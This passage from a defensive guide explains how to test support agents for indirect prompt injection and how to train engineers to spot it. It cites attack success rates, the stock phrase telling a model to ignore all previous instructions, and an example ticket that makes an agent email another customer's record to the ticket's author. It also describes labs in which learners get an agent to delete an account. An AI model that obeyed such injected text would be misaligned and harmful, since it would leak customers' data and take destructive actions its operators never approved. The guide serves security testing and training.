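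Repeating an attack raises its success rate, but by less than it would if the attempts were independent. CAISI tried attacks with five different goals against an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25 attempts at each goal. Independent attempts with a 57% success rate would almost certainly have achieved every goal. In the figures that Schneier quotes for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.1% of single attempts succeeded, and attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 20.0% of scenarios. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be about 38%. The likely reason is that attacks nearly always fail in some cases and succeed early in others.

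Repeated attempts help an attacker more if the attacker learns from each failure. Many of the competition's participants tried an attack, read the agent's response and adjusted the text before submitting it. A fixed list of texts doesn't test how well an agent resists attackers who adapt like this.

The team should therefore count the different texts it has tried as well as the runs. Suppose the testers write five texts for each combination of the support agent's four sources and two markers, and run every text ten times. That makes 400 runs but only 40 texts. If the marker never appears, a cautious tester would count this as 40 attempts, in which case the marker could still appear at a rate of up to about 7%. Even the 40 texts may share a weakness if one person wrote them all.

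A single average can also hide important differences between attacks. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 7.9% of runs overall. In a larger set of runs on two of the scenarios, it resisted all 60 attempts to pass off an invented authority but gave up a secret in 30 out of 60. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed nearly the opposite pattern, failing 26 times on the first scenario and 3 times on the second. The support agent's testers should report results for each source and each marker separately, and consider each rate together with the harm that the marker represents, because a 2% rate for leaking a customer's address deserves more attention than a 20% rate for a clumsy sentence.

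### How a test can give false comfort

Many first-time testers use the best-known injection phrase, a command to ignore all previous instructions. Zhan and colleagues placed a version of it before each hostile instruction. It nearly doubled the attacks' success rate against GPT-4, from 24% to 47%, but against Claude 2 the rate fell from 11.4% to 3.4%. A tester who used only that phrase would have thought Claude 2 safer than it was. The phrase has since become more famous, and model makers have had years to train against it. In *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), Cui, Wu and colleagues tested 37 real applications with 143,745 queries and found that simple attack instructions worked better than complex ones. A good test includes plain requests that fit the ticket, as well as texts that differ in tone, length and the reason they give.

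Small mistakes in adapting a published attack can weaken it. One of AgentDojo's standard attacks addresses the user and the model by name. With the wrong user's name, its success rate against GPT-4o fell from 45.8% to 23.2%, and the wrong model's name had almost the same effect. A team that copies the attack without changing the names will underestimate how vulnerable its agent is.

Fixed test sets are convenient, but they become outdated. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute used some of AgentDojo's workspace tasks to write new attacks for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent, then tried them on other workspace tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing one. *AgentDrift* (2026) cites researchers who used a simple filter to reduce the attack success rate to zero on four public benchmarks and concluded that the benchmarks needed strengthening.

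Public attacks can also be harmless because they were found on a weaker model. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that had worked against the open model Qwen but against none of the closed models. A team that runs them on a closed model and sees no success learns almost nothing. Attacks found on weak models seldom worked on strong ones, while the 44 selected attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44–81% of the time.

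Adding more test cases doesn't help much if they are all alike. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) lists nine ways in which injections differ. For example, an injection may be visible to the user or hidden, may act at once or wait for a condition, and may be about the user's topic or something else. Nine existing benchmarks together left 13% of the possible pairs of such features untested. When the researchers altered 40 AgentDojo cases to fill gaps, some of the altered injections succeeded where the originals had failed. Testers can use the same list to vary their own injections.

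A test that plants instructions only in tool outputs can also miss a weakness to instructions in tool descriptions. Sakib and colleagues put identical text in either a tool's output or its description. Gemini 3 Flash's attack success rate was 8.8% for outputs and 74.6% for descriptions, while GPT-4.1's fell from 54.9% to 6.8%. The ranking reversed in 35 of 78 pairs of models, so a team that tests only outputs could choose the less safe of two models. Most models had no large hidden weakness, though, and the median increase over the output-only rate was 1.4 percentage points. The shop can leave descriptions out of its test while it writes all of its own tools, but it needs to include them as soon as it connects a helpdesk company's server.

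### Testing again after a change

A test result applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. On the same collection of attacks, Dziemian and colleagues measured a success rate of 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Changing the model can also make an agent more vulnerable. If the shop moved from GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna, a less capable variant, the attack success rate within 15 attempts on the benchmark that Schneier quotes would more than double, to 43.9%. Settings also affect the result. Against Kimi K2, 35% of the collected attacks succeeded with reasoning switched off and 30% with it on.

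The team should therefore repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the standing instructions, a tool or its description, the memory, or the harness. It should record the versions with each result. If the provider can update a model without changing its name, the team also needs to test on a schedule.

The team doesn't need to do the full 400 runs after every change. Direct checks of the harness's limits take very little time and can run with every code change, along with a short list of planted texts that worked in the past and their clean runs. Before a release, the team should run the full set and add new texts, preferably written by someone who hasn't worked on the defences. It also helps to withhold some texts from the engineers who adjust the standing instructions, because they may otherwise write instructions that stop those texts and little else.

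## How to run the training and check that it worked

Most engineers can repeat the definition of prompt injection after a talk, but the shop needs them to notice, before the support agent goes live, that a stranger can write the text of a ticket. The course should therefore be mostly practice in reviewing agents, and the trainer should test the engineers on designs they haven't seen before.

### What a trained developer should be able to do

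The four learning goals below are things a developer does, so a trainer can mark them right or wrong. "Understand prompt injection" is a poor learning goal because a trainer can't observe it.

| Goal | A good answer for the support agent | An answer that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Name who can write each part of a tool output | Anyone can write the complaint, the subject line and the file names, but only the shop's software writes the ticket number | The ticket comes from our own database |
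| Find a path to a sink and describe the worst result | The complaint can make the agent look up another customer and email that record to the ticket's author | The complaint might confuse the model |
| Propose a limit outside the model | The harness supplies the verified account behind the ticket, and get_customer accepts no other | Tell the model to ignore orders in tickets |
| Say what risk remains | A dishonest ticket can still win a refund up to the cap | None |

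Three of these goals resemble good practice in teaching ordinary secure programming. *A Systematic Mapping Study on Teaching of Security Concepts in Programming Courses* (Torbunova, Ashraf and Porres, 2024) reviewed 24 studies of university teaching and recommends teaching the flaw, the harm it does and the countermeasure. Only 14 of the 24 covered all three.

Being able to say what risk remains is a separate goal of the training because the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants developers to know that some risk always remains, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. An engineer who finishes the course believing that limiting what tools can do has solved the problem has not met this goal.

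### A half-day plan

This plan fits into four hours. It is a proposal, not a tested course, and the times are estimates.

| Time | Activity | What the engineers produce |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00–9:40 | First design review, without hints | A written verdict on each of eight designs |
| 9:40–10:10 | Live demonstration | An explanation of what went wrong |
| 10:10–11:00 | Tracing | A list of sources, sinks and paths for two agents |
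| 11:00–11:15 | Break | |
| 11:15–12:05 | Repair | Changed code, and a sentence on the remaining risk |
| 12:05–12:45 | Second design review | A written verdict on each of eight new designs |
| 12:45–13:00 | Answers and discussion | |

For the first review, the trainer hands out eight one-page designs and asks which ones the engineers would approve. Each page lists an agent's tools, where their data comes from and what the harness enforces. The engineers work alone and in writing, because in a discussion one knowledgeable person could find the flaws for everyone. The invitation should call the morning a workshop on agent design, since a title that mentions prompt injection would be a hint. The trainer collects the answers without discussing them yet.

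For the demonstration, the trainer gives ticket 4417 to the isolated test copy of the support agent. The trainer shows the engineers only the agent's report that it has answered the ticket, and asks them whether anything went wrong. Most will probably say no. The trainer then opens the log of tool calls, which shows that the agent sent the second customer's record to the ticket's author.

The trainer should rehearse the demonstration with the model the company uses, which may well resist the injection in the ticket every time. In that case the trainer can show this, then switch to a weaker model and say so. The trainer can also send the forbidden call straight to the harness, to show that the original get_customer would have returned the record to any model that called it. If the trainer passes off the weaker model's failure as that of the company's model, somebody will find out, and the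 engineers will have a reason to dismiss the rest of the course.

In the tracing session, the engineers spend about 20 minutes on the support agent and 30 on an agent their own company runs or plans to build. They follow the steps from listing tool outputs to writing down the worst result of each path. At least one of the agents they practise on that morning should have a path that a limit already blocks, so they also learn to recognise a safe design.

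For the repair, pairs of engineers get the code for the four tools and must stop the leak. They then run three checks on their work.

- A direct call that asks for a different customer's record must fail.
- The agent must still be able to answer an honest ticket.
- The agent must not leak the record when it handles ticket 4417.

A pair that only adds a warning to the standing instructions will fail the first check, though it may pass the last if the model obeys the warning. Developers can learn the difference between a request to the model and a limit on the tool more clearly from that failure than from a slide. Finally, each pair writes one sentence on what an attacker could still do.

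The second review has the same form as the first but uses new designs. The engineers hear the answers to both reviews only at the end. If the trainer plans to reuse the designs with another group, the engineers should leave the pages in the room.

### What to add for tool authors, reviewers and managers

Tool authors may work for another company and never see the agent that uses their tool, but they control what it returns, how its error messages read and which arguments it accepts. In an extra 45 minutes of training, they could mark who can write each field in the output of get_customer and remove the fields no task needs. They could also rewrite an error message so it no longer repeats text a stranger supplied.

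Reviewers need practice in judging fixes as well as finding flaws. The trainer could give them four proposed fixes for ticket 4417:

- a warning to the model in the standing instructions
- a rule that replies go only to the ticket's author
- a look-up limited to the name typed on the ticket form
- a look-up limited to the logged-in account behind the ticket, with the reply going to that account's address

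Only the last one reliably stops the leak. The other three all sound reasonable in a meeting, which makes the exercise useful.

Managers can skip the tracing. They should see the demonstration and then make a decision they are responsible for, such as how much the support agent may refund in a day. They should also name the person who accepts the remaining risk and set aside time for reviews. Some developers in the Chinese interviews lacked time, and a course for engineers can't give it to them.

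### Exercises that already exist

Trainers can use some existing material on prompt injection. But some of it covers only attacks typed by the user, so it's important to check where the hostile text enters.

*A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (Feng and Baker-Robinson, 2025) describes a course that Portland State University offered in spring and autumn 2024. Students first try out language models, then build applications with them, attack such applications, and finally use models for security work. One of the attacks is a clear case of indirect prompt injection.

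The students get an agent with two tools, one that searches a set of documents and one that runs commands. The agent's code passes on whatever the search returns, and the command tool runs whatever it receives. In the published example, a user asks about the abilities of the Pokémon Bulbasaur. The search returns a poisoned document, and the agent runs a command that fetches the university's home page. The command is harmless, so it works as a marker action. The agent then lists the command's name among Bulbasaur's abilities in its answer, which gives students something odd to trace back to its cause.

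Feng and Baker-Robinson compare indirect prompt injection to a known attack on web pages, in which attacker-controlled data travels from a source to a sink. Web engineers who know that attack should find prompt injection easier to follow.

The course also includes a repair in an earlier exercise about a database agent. The agent's first tool accepts any database command, so a user can ask the agent to delete a table. Students then work with a narrower tool that runs one fixed type of query and accepts only letters and digits as a username. These limits prevent both the deletion and a SQL injection attack.

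The repaired tool still has a flaw, because it returns the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of whichever user the agent names. If this agent also read text from strangers, an injected instruction could name another user, just as ticket 4417 names a second customer. A trainer could ask engineers who have just seen the repair to identify the remaining risk.

The poisoned-document exercise needs some updating. Its agent requests tools by writing plain text in a fixed layout, and the document imitates that layout. This trick may fail on an agent that uses a provider's structured tool calls. Feng and Baker-Robinson have published the slides, lab exercises, source code and recorded lectures for others to use and change, so a trainer can rebuild the exercise around a current agent.

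The security company PortSwigger offers online labs in which the learner plays the attacker. In *Indirect prompt injection*, a user called Carlos often asks a shop's live chat about a leather jacket, and the learner has to get Carlos's account deleted. The lab covers indirect injection because the victim is an ordinary user asking an ordinary question. *Exploiting AI agents to perform destructive actions* has the same goal, but the agent is a scanner that examines user-written content while it is logged in as Carlos. This lab illustrates the confused deputy well because the scanner has a login that the learner lacks.

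Both labs use a live language model, and PortSwigger warns that learners may have to rephrase their text or try again, so the trainer should allow extra time. The scanner lab records what learners send to the model, so nobody should paste company data into it. The goal in both labs is a successful attack, so the trainer has to teach the fix separately.

In *InjectLab*, Howard (2025) sorts attacks on language models into six tactics and 19 techniques, and proposes using them in workshops. Each test file contains a prompt, a safe reply and an unsafe one. A small program copies the prompt for someone to paste into a chatbot. The attacker in these tests is therefore the person typing, even when a technique's name could also describe an indirect attack. Howard acknowledges that the framework rests more on "structured conjecture" and hands-on work than on formal research. It could help a trainer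 vary the wording of planted texts, but engineers who practised only with its test files would keep expecting attacks to come from the user.

| Exercise | Where the hostile text enters | What the trainer should add |
|---|---|---|
| Portland State, poisoned document | A document that a tool retrieves | A current agent, and a repair of the command tool |
| Portland State, database agent | The user's own request | A second tool that returns a stranger's text |
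| PortSwigger, live chat | Content the chat reads while serving another user | The repair |
| PortSwigger, scanner | Content written by other users | The repair, and a warning about data collection |
| InjectLab | The prompt that the user types | A tool output to plant the text in, and a check of the agent's actions |

For a half-day course, the poisoned document is probably the best starting point because a trainer can change both its tools and data. The PortSwigger labs would suit engineers who want to practise afterwards.

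### Evidence that such training works

None of the studies described here measured whether training helps developers find indirect injection. Feng and Baker-Robinson's paper gives no learning results. The nearest evidence, from courses on ordinary programming flaws, is fairly weak.

*Towards Personalizing Secure Programming Education with LLM-Injected Vulnerabilities* (Frazier and Damevski, 2026) tested whether students learn better from flaws in their own code. Its system, InjectEd, uses a language model to add a known type of security flaw to a student's finished project and, despite its name, has nothing to do with prompt injection. The 71 participants, from two undergraduate courses, saw either their own project with an added flaw or a textbook example of the same type of flaw. They then rated the example and their own learning on 12 five-point scales.

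Only one of the 12 ratings differed significantly between the groups. Students who saw their own code reported less confusion, with an average of 1.93 against 2.37. With 12 comparisons, one such result could easily be luck. If the ratings were independent and the method had no effect, the chance of at least one significant difference at the 5% level would still be:

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

The ratings aren't independent, so the true chance is different, but a single positive result out of 12 clearly needs repeating.

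Frazier and Damevski's table doesn't support their claim that the students who saw their own code consistently gave slightly higher ratings for learning. The textbook group rated its understanding higher (4.40 against 4.27) and was more confident (4.33 against 4.15). The group with its own code rated itself higher on fixing flaws and on seeing a connection with the real world. None of these differences was significant.

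The students' comments were more favourable, and some found it eye-opening to see a flaw in their own work. That is a reasonable argument for spending part of the tracing session on the company's own agent, since engineers may at least find it more interesting, but the comments don't show that they will find more flaws.

A larger problem is that the students only rated themselves, and someone can feel confident about recognising a flaw and then miss it. Torbunova and colleagues found the same weakness throughout their review. In 17 of the 24 studies, researchers gave students a survey after the teaching that didn't test their knowledge. Only seven studies used a survey that did, and five of those also used one beforehand. The reviewers recommend knowledge tests, programming tasks, grades and analysis of students' code instead. Their review covers university courses up to 2023, and its lists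 of flaws and attacks include SQL injection but not prompt injection.

Many companies already train staff to recognise phishing emails, but the results of that training, good or bad, may not predict the results of this course. An employee judges an email in a few seconds, in the middle of other work, while an engineer can study a design for an hour and change it. A trainer can still borrow one advantage of simulated phishing emails, which is that they measure what people do at work rather than what they say at the end of a class.

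### A fair test of the engineers

The two design reviews in the half-day plan can show much more than a survey, provided some of the designs are sound. If all eight designs had a flaw, an engineer could get full marks by rejecting everything.

The most useful secure designs to include in the test are nearly identical to flawed ones, so engineers can't pass just by learning that agents that read email are dangerous. They have to check what the harness enforces.

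| Flawed version | Sound version |
|---|---|
| An agent reads suppliers' invoices and pays the account number printed on each one | It pays only the account number already on file, up to the value of the order |
| An agent reads meeting invitations from anyone and can share any of the user's files with the sender | It can share only the files that the user chose for that meeting |
| An agent reads public bug reports and runs tests on a developer's own machine | It runs the tests on a disposable machine with no keys and no network access |
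| An agent reads a staff wiki that every employee can edit, and can reset anyone's password | It can reset only the password of the employee who is using it |

For the test, a design is sound if, on every path, a limit outside the model reduces the possible harm to something the company has agreed to accept. Each page should state what that is. A sound design can still carry some risk, since a supplier could send an invoice for goods it never delivered. Two experienced reviewers should judge the designs separately before the test. If they disagree about one, the trainer should rewrite it or leave it out.

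Each engineer should see only one version of a design. The trainer gives half of the engineers the flawed invoice agent and the other half the sound one, and splits the other designs the same way. Half of the group should also get the two sets of designs in the opposite order, because if everyone got an easier set second, their improvement would look like learning.

An answer counts as finding the flaw only if it names the source, the sink and the harm, so "This looks risky" doesn't count. Rejecting a sound design because of prompt injection counts as a false alarm. The marker shouldn't know which engineer wrote an answer, or whether it was written before or after the course.

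People often do better at a task the second time, even without training in between. The trainer therefore needs a comparison group that does both reviews, the same length of time apart, before taking the course. The fairest way to choose this group is to draw lots to decide which teams take the course now and which take it in three months. Members of a team should take it at the same time, because trained engineers will talk to their teammates. Everyone gets the course eventually, so managers should find this easier to accept than a permanent control group.

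After three months, both groups review a third set of designs, and then the comparison group takes the course. The delay matters because developers will need to use the training months later, when a colleague proposes a new tool, and a test on the same morning mostly measures whether they can use something they heard two hours earlier.

The results are more reliable for groups than for individuals. If an engineer reviews four flawed designs, one lucky guess raises the score by 25 percentage points. Twenty engineers give 80 answers, and a measured rate near 50% then has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The real margin is wider, because one person's answers tend to be similar. A company with six engineers can still use the reviews to decide what to teach next, but not to prove that the course works.

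### An illustrative result

In a hypothetical example, 25 engineers each review four flawed designs and four sound ones, both before and after the course. Each round gives 100 answers about flawed designs and 100 about sound ones.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found, out of 100 | 30 | 75 |
| Flaws missed | 70 | 25 |
| False alarms, out of 100 sound designs | 10 | 35 |
| Share of all rejections that were right | 75% | 68% |

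After the course, the engineers find far more flaws, but they also reject more than three times as many sound designs. Some of the improvement must come from rejecting more designs of every kind, so reporting only the first row would overstate the course's success.

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they raise an alarm. It measures the first as d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

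d′ = z(share of flaws found) − z(share of false alarms)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, higher percentages become positive and lower ones negative. Someone who rejected designs at random would score 0.

- Before the course: d′ = −0.52 − (−1.28) = 0.76
- After the course: d′ = 0.67 − (−0.39) = 1.06

The engineers became only moderately better at telling flawed designs from sound ones. If their judgement had stayed at 0.76 while they grew suspicious enough to raise false alarms 35% of the time, they would have found about 65% of the flaws. On this model, greater suspicion accounts for about 35 of the 45 percentage points by which detection rose, and better judgement for only about 10. The exact split is uncertain because the model assumes bell curves.

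Greater suspicion may still be worthwhile, depending on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In real work, flawed designs are probably rarer than in the test. Suppose a company reviews 200 designs a year and 20 of them are flawed.

| In a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found, out of 20 | 6 | 15 |
| False alarms, out of 180 sound designs | 18 | 63 |
| Share of all rejections that were right | 25% | 19% |

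The course leads reviewers to find nine more flaws and raise 45 more false alarms, or five false alarms for every additional flaw. If each false alarm takes two hours to clear up, the company spends ten hours on them per additional flaw. That is worthwhile if the flaw would have leaked customers' addresses. But developers who hear four unfounded objections for every correct one may stop listening to reviewers, and the calculation doesn't include that risk.

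The trainer should look at which sound designs the engineers rejected. If they objected to agents that read untrusted text but couldn't do anything harmful with it, they learned to find sources but not to check for a sink. If they objected to the agent that pays only accounts on file, they don't recognise an effective limit. Both groups need more practice with sound designs, and a more frightening demonstration would make the problem worse.

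If the comparison group went from finding 30% of the flaws to 40% without any teaching, practice alone probably explains ten points of the trained group's 45-point gain. The two groups' false alarms need to be compared in the same way. If the trained engineers were back to finding 35% of the flaws after three months, the course would have had little lasting effect.

### Reminders at work

Engineers who know about the attack can still forget to look for it, and a half-day course may not change that for long. A question at the right moment costs much less. The shop could add this one to its template for agent designs and to its code reviews:

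*Who could have written the text this tool returns, and what is the worst thing the agent could do if it obeyed that text?*

The answer should be a sentence that names people and actions. Developers would soon tick a box out of habit, just as users confirm approval prompts without reading them. A reviewer can check an answer such as "Customers write the gift message, and the agent could email the recipient's record to them." If the answer is "Not applicable", the reviewer should send the design back unless the author explains why nobody outside the team can affect the text.

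The question should appear only on proposed code changes that touch a tool, a tool's description, the agent's permissions or its memory. A simple script can add it to those changes. If it appeared on every change, engineers would learn to skip it. The team can keep its list of sources and sinks in the code repository, so that whoever adds a tool also has to update the list.

If only the trained teams receive reminders, the test described above can't separate the effect of the reminders from that of the course. A company with enough teams could separate them by giving a third group the reminder question without the course. If that group finds nearly as many flaws as the trained one, inattention was the main problem, and most of the company's engineers could skip the half-day course. If it finds few, the engineers probably needed the explanation.

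Three months after the course, the trainer can also read a sample of recent designs from all the groups and count how many identify who wrote each tool output. This requires no test and measures what engineers do when no trainer is present. The agent's logs can provide examples for later courses. The NCSC recommends monitoring for suspicious activity such as failed tool calls, and a call that a limit blocked last month would be a more convincing example than an invented ticket.

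### What standards ask of developer training

A trainer who needs support from management can point to the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). It requires organisations to include AI in their security training, review that content regularly and tailor it to people's roles. Developers must receive training in secure coding and system design specific to AI. All staff must keep up with new threats and, where possible, ways to reduce them. The code is voluntary, so these requirements are not legal duties.

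The European standards body ETSI (2025) adopted almost the same wording in its technical specification TS 104 223 in April 2025. In December it turned the requirements into a European Standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), with matching training provisions. National standards bodies had to publish or endorse the standard by 30 September 2026.

The training provisions in the UK code and the European Standard don't mention indirect prompt injection, although the introductions to both documents list it among the risks that set AI apart from other software. The provision on threat modelling gives three other attacks as examples, all aimed at a model's training data or at what the model reveals about that data. A company could therefore satisfy the wording with a course on poisoned training data, without teaching anyone to ask who wrote a ticket.

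Other provisions fit the four learning goals more closely. Developers have to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, which is the reason for narrowing get_customer. They have to repeat their threat modelling whenever somebody adds or changes a setting, which supports putting the question into design and code reviews. If developers find a threat they can't resolve, they have to tell the organisation that runs the system, which then has to inform its users. To do that, engineers first need to learn to describe the remaining risk.

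The training provisions set no minimum length, no test and no pass mark. A company might try to meet them with an attendance list. The results of the two design reviews and the retest would be much better evidence, and the company could also use them to see which part of the course to change.
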